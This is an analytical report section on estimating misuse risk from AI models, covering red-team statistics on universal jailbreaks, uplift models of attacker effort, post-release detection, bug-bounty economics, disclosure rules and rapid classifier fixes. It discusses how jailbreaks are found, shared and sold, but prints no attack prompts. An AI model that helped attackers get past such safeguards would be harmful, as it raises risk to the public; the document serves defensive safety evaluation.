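"No universal jailbreak found" is the best result a red team can deliver, but it still leaves a range of possible rates. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is then e^(−λH). To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the developer looks for the rate at which an empty-handed test would have only a 5% chance:

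e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / H ≈ 3 / H

For 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.003 per hour, or about one jailbreak every 330 hours. If malicious users then spend 100,000 hours attacking the released model, such as 1,000 people working for 100 hours each, they could find up to 300 jailbreaks. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 300.

The table applies the formula to the two Anthropic results in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all ten questions in Sharma and colleagues' study, or to all eight in Cunningham and colleagues' test of their final system.

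| Test with no finds | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Most finds expected in 100,000 attacker hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | One per 330 hours | 300 |
| Final system, 1,736 hours | One per 580 hours | 170 |
| 2025 prototype, 4,720 hours | One per 1,580 hours | 63 |

These limits assume that attackers are about as skilled as the testers, face the same safeguards and want answers to similar questions. They also assume that testers report everything they find. If a tester sells a jailbreak elsewhere instead of reporting it, the developer records no jailbreak, just as it would if the tester had found none.

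The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable, which is probably wrong. Nobody in the public challenge answered all eight questions in less than 33 hours. If 100 people had each spent ten hours on that system, they would probably have found nothing in 1,000 hours of work, even though a skilled person could break it in 50. This makes the prototype's 4,720 hours look less reassuring, because the average active participant spent less time than the fastest finisher in the later challenge. The systems were different, so this doesn't prove that the participants stopped too early, but the total hours can't rule it out.

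The developer can avoid part of this problem by counting people who made a serious effort. If 20 testers each work for at least 100 hours and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar effort succeeds is about 14%, because testers with a 14% chance of success would all fail only about 5% of the time. At that limit, about seven of 50 equally capable attackers would be expected to succeed.

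Skill matters at least as much as time. Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four successive designs. They count a weakness as high-risk if it yields answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it does so on all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
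| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None |

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore didn't hold for more capable attackers. A company could still argue that novices are no better at finding jailbreaks than bounty participants, but it would also have to argue that novices won't get hold of the experts' jailbreaks.

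The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses, at about one per 200,000 queries, compared with one per 53,000 for the oldest. This is encouraging, but the final rate is based on only one weakness in 198,000 queries. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, that many queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards by then, so the bounties didn't test the systems under the same conditions.

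Lengthening a test strengthens the evidence only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 attacker hours would produce no more than one universal jailbreak on average, testers would have to work for 300,000 hours without finding any. That is about 150 people working full time for a year, and the developer would probably want to change the safeguards in the meantime. The developer can shorten the test if it has evidence that its testers find jailbreaks faster than attackers would. Testers ten times as fast would need 30,000 hours, but the developer would have to measure that advantage, for example by giving testers and novices the same older system to break.

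## Converting attacker effort into a risk estimate

A developer can't tell whether safeguards are good enough just from the time a red team needs to get past them. If a red team needs 50 hours, that is a much larger share of the effort for someone who would give up after a month than for someone prepared to work for a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore use an "uplift model", which combines the red team's curves with estimates of how many people attempt an attack, how long they keep trying and how much damage they do. The result is the expected harm per year, which the developer can compare with the threshold T.

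### The formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that attackers invest in an attempt | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds without the AI model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
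| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the safeguards in place | The calculation itself |

The risk in each situation has the same form:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of all lengths, with common lengths counting for more. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, and multiplying by D turns this into damage. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without any model:

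U = R_post − R_none

Nobody measures p_post directly. The developer gets it by delaying the progress that an attacker would make with the unguarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes 15 requests a week to a model without safeguards, so 45 requests take three weeks. If evading safeguards adds two weeks, the same requests take five. The novice's chance of success after five weeks with safeguards therefore equals the chance after three weeks without them.

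The published paper's second equation, which gives the risk without AI, appears to contain a misprint. It has p_pre where the paper's definitions call for p_none. A developer who used the equation as printed would subtract the unguarded model's risk instead of the risk without AI. Any safeguard that slowed attackers would then make the calculated uplift negative, which would imply that releasing the model prevented attacks.

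### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Ten people a year attempt an attack, and each successful attack kills 10,000 people. Half of the attempts last four weeks, 30% last 12 weeks and 20% last 40 weeks. With t in weeks, the chance of success is 0.0002(t − 2) without AI and 0.002(t − 2) with the unguarded model, so the model makes success ten times as likely.

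The developer is considering two sets of safeguards. The first doubles the time per request, because evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. The second makes the attacker spend 50 hours finding a jailbreak, which then works indefinitely. This delays an attacker who works 40 hours a week by 1.25 weeks.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | No AI | Unguarded | Doubled time per request | One-off 50 hours |
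|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.04% | 0.40% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.20% | 2.00% | 0.80% | 1.75% |
| 40 weeks | 20% | 0.76% | 7.60% | 3.60% | 7.35% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **232** | **2,320** | **980** | **2,070** |

If the work takes twice as long, for example, an attacker who works for 40 weeks makes 20 weeks' worth of progress, and 0.002 × (20 − 2) is 3.6%. With the one-off jailbreak, the attacker makes 38.75 weeks' worth of progress in the same 40 weeks.

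The unguarded model adds 2,088 expected deaths a year. The first set of safeguards reduces this to 748, removing 64% of the uplift. The second set reduces it only to 1,838, removing 12%.

One entry in the table does not follow the published formula. An attacker who has four weeks and needs twice as long per request makes only two weeks' worth of progress, which gives no chance of success. But that attacker could ignore the AI model and keep the 0.04% chance of succeeding without it, so the table uses whichever chance is higher. Without this correction, the total would be 960 instead of 980.

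### One-off and recurring costs

A short delay on each request can add up to more than a one-time delay of 50 hours. For an attacker who makes 15 requests a week, doubling the time adds two hours and 40 minutes per request, which comes to more than 50 hours by the 19th request. An attacker who continues for 40 weeks gets 300 requests answered and spends 800 hours evading the safeguards. Because the total delay grows with the project, it also slows down the most persistent attackers, who have the best chance of success.

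A developer can make an attacker keep searching for new jailbreaks by fixing the ones already found. If each jailbreak still takes 50 hours to find, and the attacker looks for another only when the last one stops working, then each fix that disables the jailbreak in use adds 50 hours of work.

| How long each jailbreak works | Expected deaths per year | Uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 2,070 | 12% |
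| 5 weeks | 1,695 | 30% |
| 1.25 weeks | 965 | 65% |
| One working day | 232 | 100% |

In the last row, the attacker would spend more than six working days searching for each day of help, and would do better without the model. In practice the safeguards' benefit would be smaller, because attackers could look for the next jailbreak before they need it, or use ones that other people have found.

The benefit of each fix also depends on how different the remaining jailbreaks are. The *AI Security Leaderboard* illustrates this with two models that each have ten working jailbreaks. The first model's jailbreaks are all versions of the same idea, while the second's exploit ten independent weaknesses. A single good fix might stop all the attacks on the first model, but the developer of the second would have to find and fix ten problems.

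The leaderboard's dollar figures are one-off costs and don't show how long a jailbreak would last. They are also awkward to use in a calculation that measures effort in time. At $20 an hour, the $14,000 limit that FAR.AI reported for the two best-defended models equals 700 hours of work, but someone with savings could pay that and lose almost no time.

Evasion time also varies between people, and using the average can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose half of the attackers in the worked example find a one-off jailbreak on a forum immediately, while the other half would need 40 weeks to find one themselves. The average is 20 weeks, which gives 800 expected deaths a year. But the first half face no real safeguards and the second half gain nothing from the model, so the correct figure is halfway between 2,320 and 232, or 1,276. The developer has to calculate the risk for each evasion time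 and then average the risks.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning any error would overstate the risk. As written, most of the assumptions seem more likely to understate the risk.

| Assumption | Is it true? | Likely effect on the estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Depends on the harm | Too low if fast attacks are possible |
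| 2. A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly | False if the model attracts new attackers | Too low |
| 3. Attempts are independent | False if attackers share jailbreaks or copy each other | Too low if the evasion times leave out sharing |
| 4. The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | False for many cyberattacks | Usually too low |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order, despite the safeguards | False for attackers who adapt | Too low |
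| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | A simplification | Could go either way |

The second assumption matters because a capable model could lead people to attempt misuse who would otherwise never have tried. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their uplift study that more people could now get the rare knowledge needed to attempt biological misuse. If the guarded model in the worked example raised the number of attempts from ten to 15, expected deaths would rise from 980 to 1,470. The existing risk would stay at 232, so the uplift would rise from 748 to 1,238, an increase of about two-thirds. Deterrence could instead reduce the number of attempts.

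The fourth assumption leaves out changes in the damage per attack. A model might help a criminal choose a richer victim or demand a larger ransom, even if it saved the criminal no time. If the guarded model raised both the number of attempts and the damage per attack by half, the uplift would be 1,973, more than two and a half times the original estimate.

The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, even when the attempts are connected. But connected attempts make bad years worse, because one leaked jailbreak could help several attackers at once, and an annual average wouldn't reflect this. Sharing jailbreaks also raises the average itself, so the developer has to account for it in E(r).

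The fifth assumption is that attackers do not adapt to the safeguards. A real attacker could skip a request that was hard to get answered, or send harmless-looking requests that need no jailbreak. If half of the requests in the worked example needed no evasion, the uplift would be 1,181 instead of 748. The assumption can also produce absurd results, because it has attackers keep using the model even when they would do better without it. If each jailbreak lasted only one working day, the uncorrected formula would give 136 expected deaths a year, compared with 232 without AI. This would imply that the model prevents 96 deaths a year by slowing attackers down.

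For the sixth assumption, the upper limit on daily requests that Clymer and colleagues recommend is cautious in the red-team exercise. In the formula, however, a higher number of requests lowers the estimated uplift when evading the safeguards takes extra time for each request. If the novice needed 30 requests a week instead of 15 to make the same progress, the extra time would double and the estimated uplift would fall from 748 to 361. A cautious developer would therefore use a high limit in the exercise and a low number of necessary requests in the formula.

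The calculation uses the same distribution of time with and without the model, so it also assumes that attackers' persistence is fixed, which the list doesn't mention. Repeated refusals might make people give up sooner, while help from the model might keep someone going who would otherwise have given up after a month. If the guarded model's help extended a tenth of all attempts from four weeks to 40, and the times without the model stayed the same, the uplift would rise to 1,104.

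### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. In the baseline case, the safeguards double the time per request and the uplift is 748.

| Input and starting value | Lower value | Uplift | Higher value | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year: 10 | 1 | 75 | 100 | 7,480 |
| Deaths per successful attack: 10,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 100,000 | 7,480 |
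| How many times likelier the unguarded model makes success: 10 | 5 | 268 | 20 | 1,708 |
| Share of attempts lasting 40 weeks: 20% | 10% | 464 | 30% | 1,032 |
| Evasion time per request: 2 h 40 min | 1 h 20 min | 1,181 | 5 h 20 min | 361 |

The table uses wider ranges for attempts and deaths than for the other inputs because they are harder to measure and can distort the result more. However wrong the estimate of evasion time is, the uplift in this example must lie between zero and the unguarded model's 2,088, but attempts and deaths have no such upper limit.

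The long attempts are only a fifth of the total but account for 720 of the 980 expected deaths. A survey of how long a typical attacker would persist could therefore miss the people who contribute most of the risk.

Choosing the most likely value for each input can also make the estimate too low. Suppose experts think one, ten and 100 attempts a year are equally likely. The middle value is ten, but the average is 37. A safety case about expected harm has to use the average, which raises the uplift from 748 to about 2,770.

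Some conclusions don't depend on the number of attempts or the damage from each successful attack. The first set of safeguards removes 64% of the uplift whether there is one attempt a year or 100. Both factors also cancel out if the developer bases T on the uplift from a weaker model without safeguards, as in Clymer and colleagues' example. If the weaker model makes success five times as likely, its uplift is 928. The guarded model's uplift of 748 is lower, and it would still be lower if both figures were ten times as large. This comparison only works if the two models attract the same number of attackers and lead to equally damaging attacks.

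### Other calculations of misuse risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use a broader calculation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They start with specific attack scenarios and estimate the risk in each without AI. Experts then estimate how the numbers would change if an AI model could complete particular benchmark tasks. The researchers combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's ranges, so the result is a distribution instead of a single figure.

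*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI can change the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. None of these was consistently the main source of uplift across the nine kinds. This is evidence against the second and fourth assumptions of Clymer and colleagues, at least for cyberattacks, although it comes from estimates rather than observed crimes.

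Most of the estimates also came from an AI model simulating various security experts. The researchers invited 43 human experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

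In two of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder attackers. But the experts' ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. The apparent reduction may therefore come as much from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty as from any real effect on attackers.

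Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their calculation because they thought determined attackers could get past most of them. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would be simpler than a curve of evasion times, but it wouldn't distinguish short attempts from long ones. In the worked example, doubling the time per request removes all of the uplift from four-week attempts but only 58% from 40-week ones. A single factor would therefore have to change whenever the mix of attackers changed.

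*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a single factor for the type of access. It multiplies attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for each kind of cyberattack, then multiplies the total by the access factor. This factor is 1 for public access through an interface and lower for more restricted access. The paper estimates about $68 billion of additional harm a year from a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview with public access. Restrictions would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion.

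Cutting access that far is a demanding target, but the figure behind it is very uncertain. The researchers assume that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They split this total among the kinds of attack so that the parts would sum to it. They also chose the access factors without citing evidence for them. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that applies it to single incidents, whereas their estimate adds up many small crimes over a year.

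Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. Their estimate scales with the cost of cybercrime, and even the low end of the cost range gives about $14 billion. Their main estimate ignores AI's help to defenders, but if defensive AI cancelled all the additional harm from common attacks such as phishing and basic malware, about $18 billion would remain. Both figures rely on the researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps attackers.

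For biological weapons, they don't calculate expected harm because they consider the evidence too thin. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) does calculate it, by estimating the chance that each step in an AI model's instructions would succeed, multiplying these chances together, and weighting the result by casualties from historical data. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole procedure has a 36% chance, but at 90% per step it has a 12% chance. Overestimating each step's chance by five percentage points would therefore roughly triple the result.

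The MOCET calculation sets a, the number of attempts per year, to 30, which was the number of mass murders in 2017. That figure comes from real events, but very few people who want to kill many others try to do it with a biological weapon, so there is no clear reason to prefer it to an expert's guess.

Wisakanto and colleagues, as described in Murray and colleagues' survey of related work, propose avoiding precise values by putting likelihood and severity into bands that each cover about an order of magnitude. This makes the uncertainty obvious, but a wide band can hide a safeguard's effect. A band from 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths would contain both the worked example's uplift of 2,088 without safeguards and the 1,838 that remains after the one-off jailbreak.

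### How far to trust the result

The most important inputs to all of these calculations are guesses, because of the same lack of data that counts against a numerical threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that experts have strongly disputed earlier estimates of likelihood for weapons of mass destruction because those estimates rested on so many assumptions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures to make decisions. A developer that reported an uplift of 748 deaths a year might make a guess look like a measurement.

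Clymer and colleagues still prefer an uncertain calculation to none, and the SaferAI researchers add that people can check numerical predictions against events. If a calculation predicts that AI will multiply cybercrime losses by ten but yearly losses hardly change, some part of the calculation must be wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses is much harder to refute.

Checking the estimate against observed attacks works reasonably well for common crimes, but much less well for catastrophes. In the worked example, the guarded model leads to about one successful attack every ten years, compared with one every 43 years without AI. Even with the model available, there would be a 38% chance of no successful attack in ten years, so a decade without one would prove little. The number of attempts should be easier to check, since there are about ten a year and the police may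 discover some that fail.

A record without attacks can still rule out the most extreme estimates. If nobody had succeeded in 30 years under similar conditions, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one attack every ten years. With 10,000 deaths per attack, the existing risk would then be at most 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the true figure was 232 or 2.

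The calculation is therefore easiest to justify when a developer is comparing safeguards. The finding that a jailbreak lasting indefinitely leaves most of the uplift in place depends on many attackers persisting for months, but not on the number of attempts or the damage. A developer can test how much attacker persistence matters by trying other distributions of attacker effort. The finding is a good reason to spend money on finding and fixing jailbreaks, even if nobody knows the absolute level of risk.

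The calculation is a weaker basis for claiming that the risk is below a fixed T. A developer making that claim could report how wrong each input would have to be to change the decision. If T were 1,000 expected deaths a year, the guarded model in the worked example would pass with an uplift of 748, but it would fail with 14 attempts a year instead of ten. Experts who can't agree on the exact number of attempts may still be able to say whether 14 is plausible. If it is, they shouldn't accept this safety case.

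## Detecting and fixing failures after release

Before release, only the red team and some bounty participants attack the safeguards. After release, far more people try, and most of them have no interest in weapons. They may enjoy the challenge, resent a refusal or want followers online. Clymer and colleagues point out that these people can still raise the risk greatly, because they may share what they find with someone who wants to cause harm.

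Suppose 10,000 people experiment with a model over a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and posting it. The expected number of posts is ten, and the chance of no posts is about 0.005%. After the first post, anyone can use the jailbreak, and the safety case's estimates of evasion time are wrong until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The case therefore also has to cover how quickly the developer notices and responds to failures.

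### Three policies and a grace period

The hypothetical developer in the example safety case follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model's capabilities and its safeguards, and it releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. While the model is available, it keeps testing, and testers can spend months on one search.
3. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

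The one-month grace period is the time the developer allows itself to bring the risk back down after seeing that safeguards are failing. Clymer and colleagues call this length arbitrary, and a real developer would have to justify the length it chose. They also recommend practising the response before release.

The paper is inconsistent about when the month starts. In the summary of the safety case, it starts when the developer sees the risk rising towards T. In the full version, it starts when the developer finds that the risk is already above T, which would allow a month of unacceptable risk. Only the summary's version fits the claim that the risk stays below T. To follow the summary's version, the developer needs to know how high the risk would be a month from now if the safeguards failed today.

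### Simulating a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues estimate this with a simulation, which extends the uplift model to a risk that changes over time:

1. Simulated attackers start their attempts at random times. While the safeguards work, each attacker's chance of success grows slowly.
2. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop having any effect.
3. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep the progress they have made. The simulation finds the point at which someone with the unguarded model would have had the same chance of success, and continues from there at the faster rate.
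4. The simulation adds up the expected successes for each day and converts them to a yearly rate. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results.

With the example settings, the risk crosses the threshold T three months after the jailbreak appears, then levels off. A developer that responds within a month would have two months to spare, even if it could find no fix and had to restrict access.

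The three-month figure depends entirely on illustrative settings. The same method produces a different figure for the earlier worked example, in which the safeguards double the time per request and the uplift starts at 748 expected deaths a year.

| Time since the safeguards failed | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 980 | 748 |
| 4 weeks | 1,360 | 1,128 |
| 12 weeks | 1,760 | 1,528 |
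| 26 weeks | 2,040 | 1,808 |
| 40 weeks | 2,320 | 2,088 |

If T is 1,000, the uplift crosses it in less than four weeks, so a one-month grace period is too long. If T is 1,500, the developer has nearly 12 weeks. A developer that releases a model whose risk is just below T therefore has little time to deal with a failure.

The risk stays elevated for a time after the developer fixes the jailbreak, because attackers keep what they have learned. If the developer in this example restored the safeguards after four weeks, the uplift would still be about 950 four weeks later.

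The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. News of a working jailbreak could easily attract more people. If it doubled the number of new attempts, the uplift after four weeks would be 1,328 instead of 1,128. The assumption that the jailbroken model is as useful as the unguarded one is more cautious. The published pseudo-code also seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, but this would make the risk rise too early, not too late.

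### When harm takes days

The grace period depends on attacks being slow. If an attack takes three days, the risk reaches its full unguarded level three days after the jailbreak appears. A developer that took a month to respond would give an attacker time for ten attempts in a row.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Rapid Response*, a paper on fixing jailbreaks quickly after seeing a few examples. They expect this approach to work best when each failure does little damage and an attacker needs help over a long period. It may be inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

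Anthropic's 2025 argument for its safeguards depends on the slower kind of attack. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a six-month project could include 18 to 36 such days. An attacker who got three answers on each of those days would have 54 to 108 answers, and Anthropic thought a non-expert would need dozens. Someone who saved up questions for those days could get more.

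Anthropic also acknowledged that someone might quickly get a useful plan from the model and carry it out over months without further help. It was unsure how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis.

For fast attacks, the developer would have to respond within hours or show that the risk is acceptable even while a jailbreak is available. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures shorten the time between a report and a response, but the attacker may have had the jailbreak for weeks before anyone reported it.

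### Ways of finding failures

A developer can look for jailbreaks in its own records, on the internet and through people it pays. These sources find different things.

Offline monitoring can find a jailbreak that its user has kept secret, but a jailbreak that fools the real-time classifiers may fool the offline ones too. The developer also can't search conversations it has deleted. If it deletes them after 30 days and then receives a report of a jailbreak that attackers have used for 90 days, it can look for users from the last 30 days, but it can't find out who used the jailbreak earlier or what they learned. Keeping conversations longer would help, but it would reduce the privacy of all the other users. Anthropic's policy lists log retention as a possible part of both detecting misuse and responding to it.

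Threat intelligence covers what people share or sell elsewhere. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for universal jailbreaks, black markets for them, and leaked login keys, especially those of customers who are exempt from the classifiers. This works for open forums and markets, but probably much less well for private sales between people who know each other.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker could keep a working jailbreak private for long, because the attacker would have to find or buy it well before bounty participants and hobbyists found the same weakness. This argument is plausible for easy jailbreaks that many people could discover independently, but less convincing for one that took a rare expert hundreds of hours, since fewer people would be likely to find it again.

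### What a jailbreak is worth

Someone who finds a jailbreak will report it to a bug bounty only if doing so is more attractive than the alternatives. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid from $1,500 to $26,000, so a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find earned at most $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI has doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000.

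A finder can't be sure of receiving the full bounty. Anthropic decides what qualifies at its sole discretion, using an internal scoring guide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak, with smaller awards possible for partial successes. If a finder expects a 50% chance of getting $35,000 and otherwise nothing, reporting is worth $17,500 on average. A guaranteed sale for $20,000 is more attractive unless the finder would give up $2,500 to avoid legal trouble or a bad conscience. Many people would, but a single finder who sells is enough to cause the developer a problem.

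Someone who finds a jailbreak can also collect the bounty only once but could sell the jailbreak to several buyers. Eighteen buyers at $2,000 each would bring in $36,000, and all of them could be novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Each sale makes it more likely that someone leaks or reports the jailbreak, which limits how long the seller can keep selling it. A single rich buyer is a more serious competitor to the bounty, because that buyer can pay more and has a strong reason to keep the jailbreak secret.

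Lawful work competes for the same skills. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for methods of jailbreaking leading companies' models. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That maximum is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak, although the work requires partly different skills.

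Better safeguards make the same bounty less attractive. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find instead of 50, $35,000 comes to $350 an hour, less than Anthropic offered in 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If finding one took that long, the reward would be about $20 an hour. People might then stop looking, and a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the safeguards still work. Anthropic therefore planned to track how many people were actively red-teaming and to compare its rewards with black-market prices.

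### The dispute over disclosure rules

Some people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them, or object to the conditions for reporting. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific reporting routes for jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving biological and other unconventional weapons, a researcher first had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

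These agreements are broad. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may warn a second company when the same jailbreak works on its model. They also object that companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see, and that low grades help the companies' reputations.

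At other companies, researchers may get no reply from a person. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and both authors work in red-teaming, so they would benefit from better reporting channels. But the published terms of the two bounties support what they say about confidentiality.

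Companies have responded in different ways:

- Google, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback options in its products. The two authors tried these and found no way to describe a jailbreak method.
- OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports. The company handles those in private campaigns. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* says that OpenAI has since made its biology bounty permanent, still with a non-disclosure agreement.
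- Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 from anyone, without such an agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and there was no equivalent for biology when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote.

Keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret seems justified even after a fix, because someone could adapt the jailbreak or try it on another model. The safety argument for hiding that a jailbreak existed, or how long the company took to fix it, is much weaker, and reviewers need this information to judge whether a grace period is realistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers publish a general account after the fix or a set delay. They also want an independent clearinghouse to pass reports to every affected company and publish statistics on how often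 jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

### How well quick fixes work

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They used six known attack strategies. For each, they had a language model write 1,000 variations on a single successful attack, then trained an input classifier on the variations along with harmless prompts. They averaged the results over three models. The success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified versions the classifier hadn't seen. Without the variations, about 12% of all the attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 per strategy.

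Anthropic applied the method to about 16,000 prompts from the red-team exercise that Sharma and colleagues ran on its early classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variations of attacks from the first half, and tested it on the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days more. The new classifier also caused the rise in false positives on difficult biology questions mentioned earlier.

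Dividing the prompts by date makes this a better test than dividing them at random, because the classifier was tested on attacks made after those it was trained on. But all the prompts came from the same exercise, and many participants probably kept refining their own earlier ideas, so the later attacks may have closely resembled the ones in the training data. The prompts were also recordings, so nobody could adapt their attacks to the new classifier.

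Neither experiment shows that retraining would stop a new kind of attack. The modified attacks in the study by Peng and colleagues still belonged to the six known strategies. The study also assumed that the developer could recognise every successful jailbreak afterwards, which is difficult if monitoring misses the attack. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around retrained classifiers and require different defences. It says that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, but that developing a new defence takes weeks or months. If a new defence took more than a month, a developer with a one-month grace period could only keep its promise by restricting access.

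Clymer and colleagues suggest a more demanding test. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different member of the red team. The testers then try to keep their versions working while the developer tries to block them. This measures how long a jailbreak keeps working when people adapt it, without the developer having to wait for testers to find many separate jailbreaks.

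There is also one public example of a fix to a released model. In June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was offline because of US government export controls, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure does not cover new techniques. Anthropic announced the fix 18 days after the suspension began, but this is weak evidence of its normal speed, since it was working with the government at the same time.

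### Setting triggers in advance

Once a jailbreak appears, restricting a popular model costs money and annoys customers, so the developer is under pressure to wait for more evidence. It can make delay harder by deciding beforehand which measurements will lead to action.

Anthropic's policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show whether the risk was still acceptable. In its 2025 report, the company listed signs it would monitor, such as public jailbreaks, black-market prices and leaked credentials. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, a senior official would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". The list includes few numerical thresholds for judging whether a change is material, and Anthropic describes the possible responses as examples, not commitments. Its 2026 draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is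 more specific. Anthropic gives a higher score to a technique that is already public and can raise the rating when no fix is likely soon.

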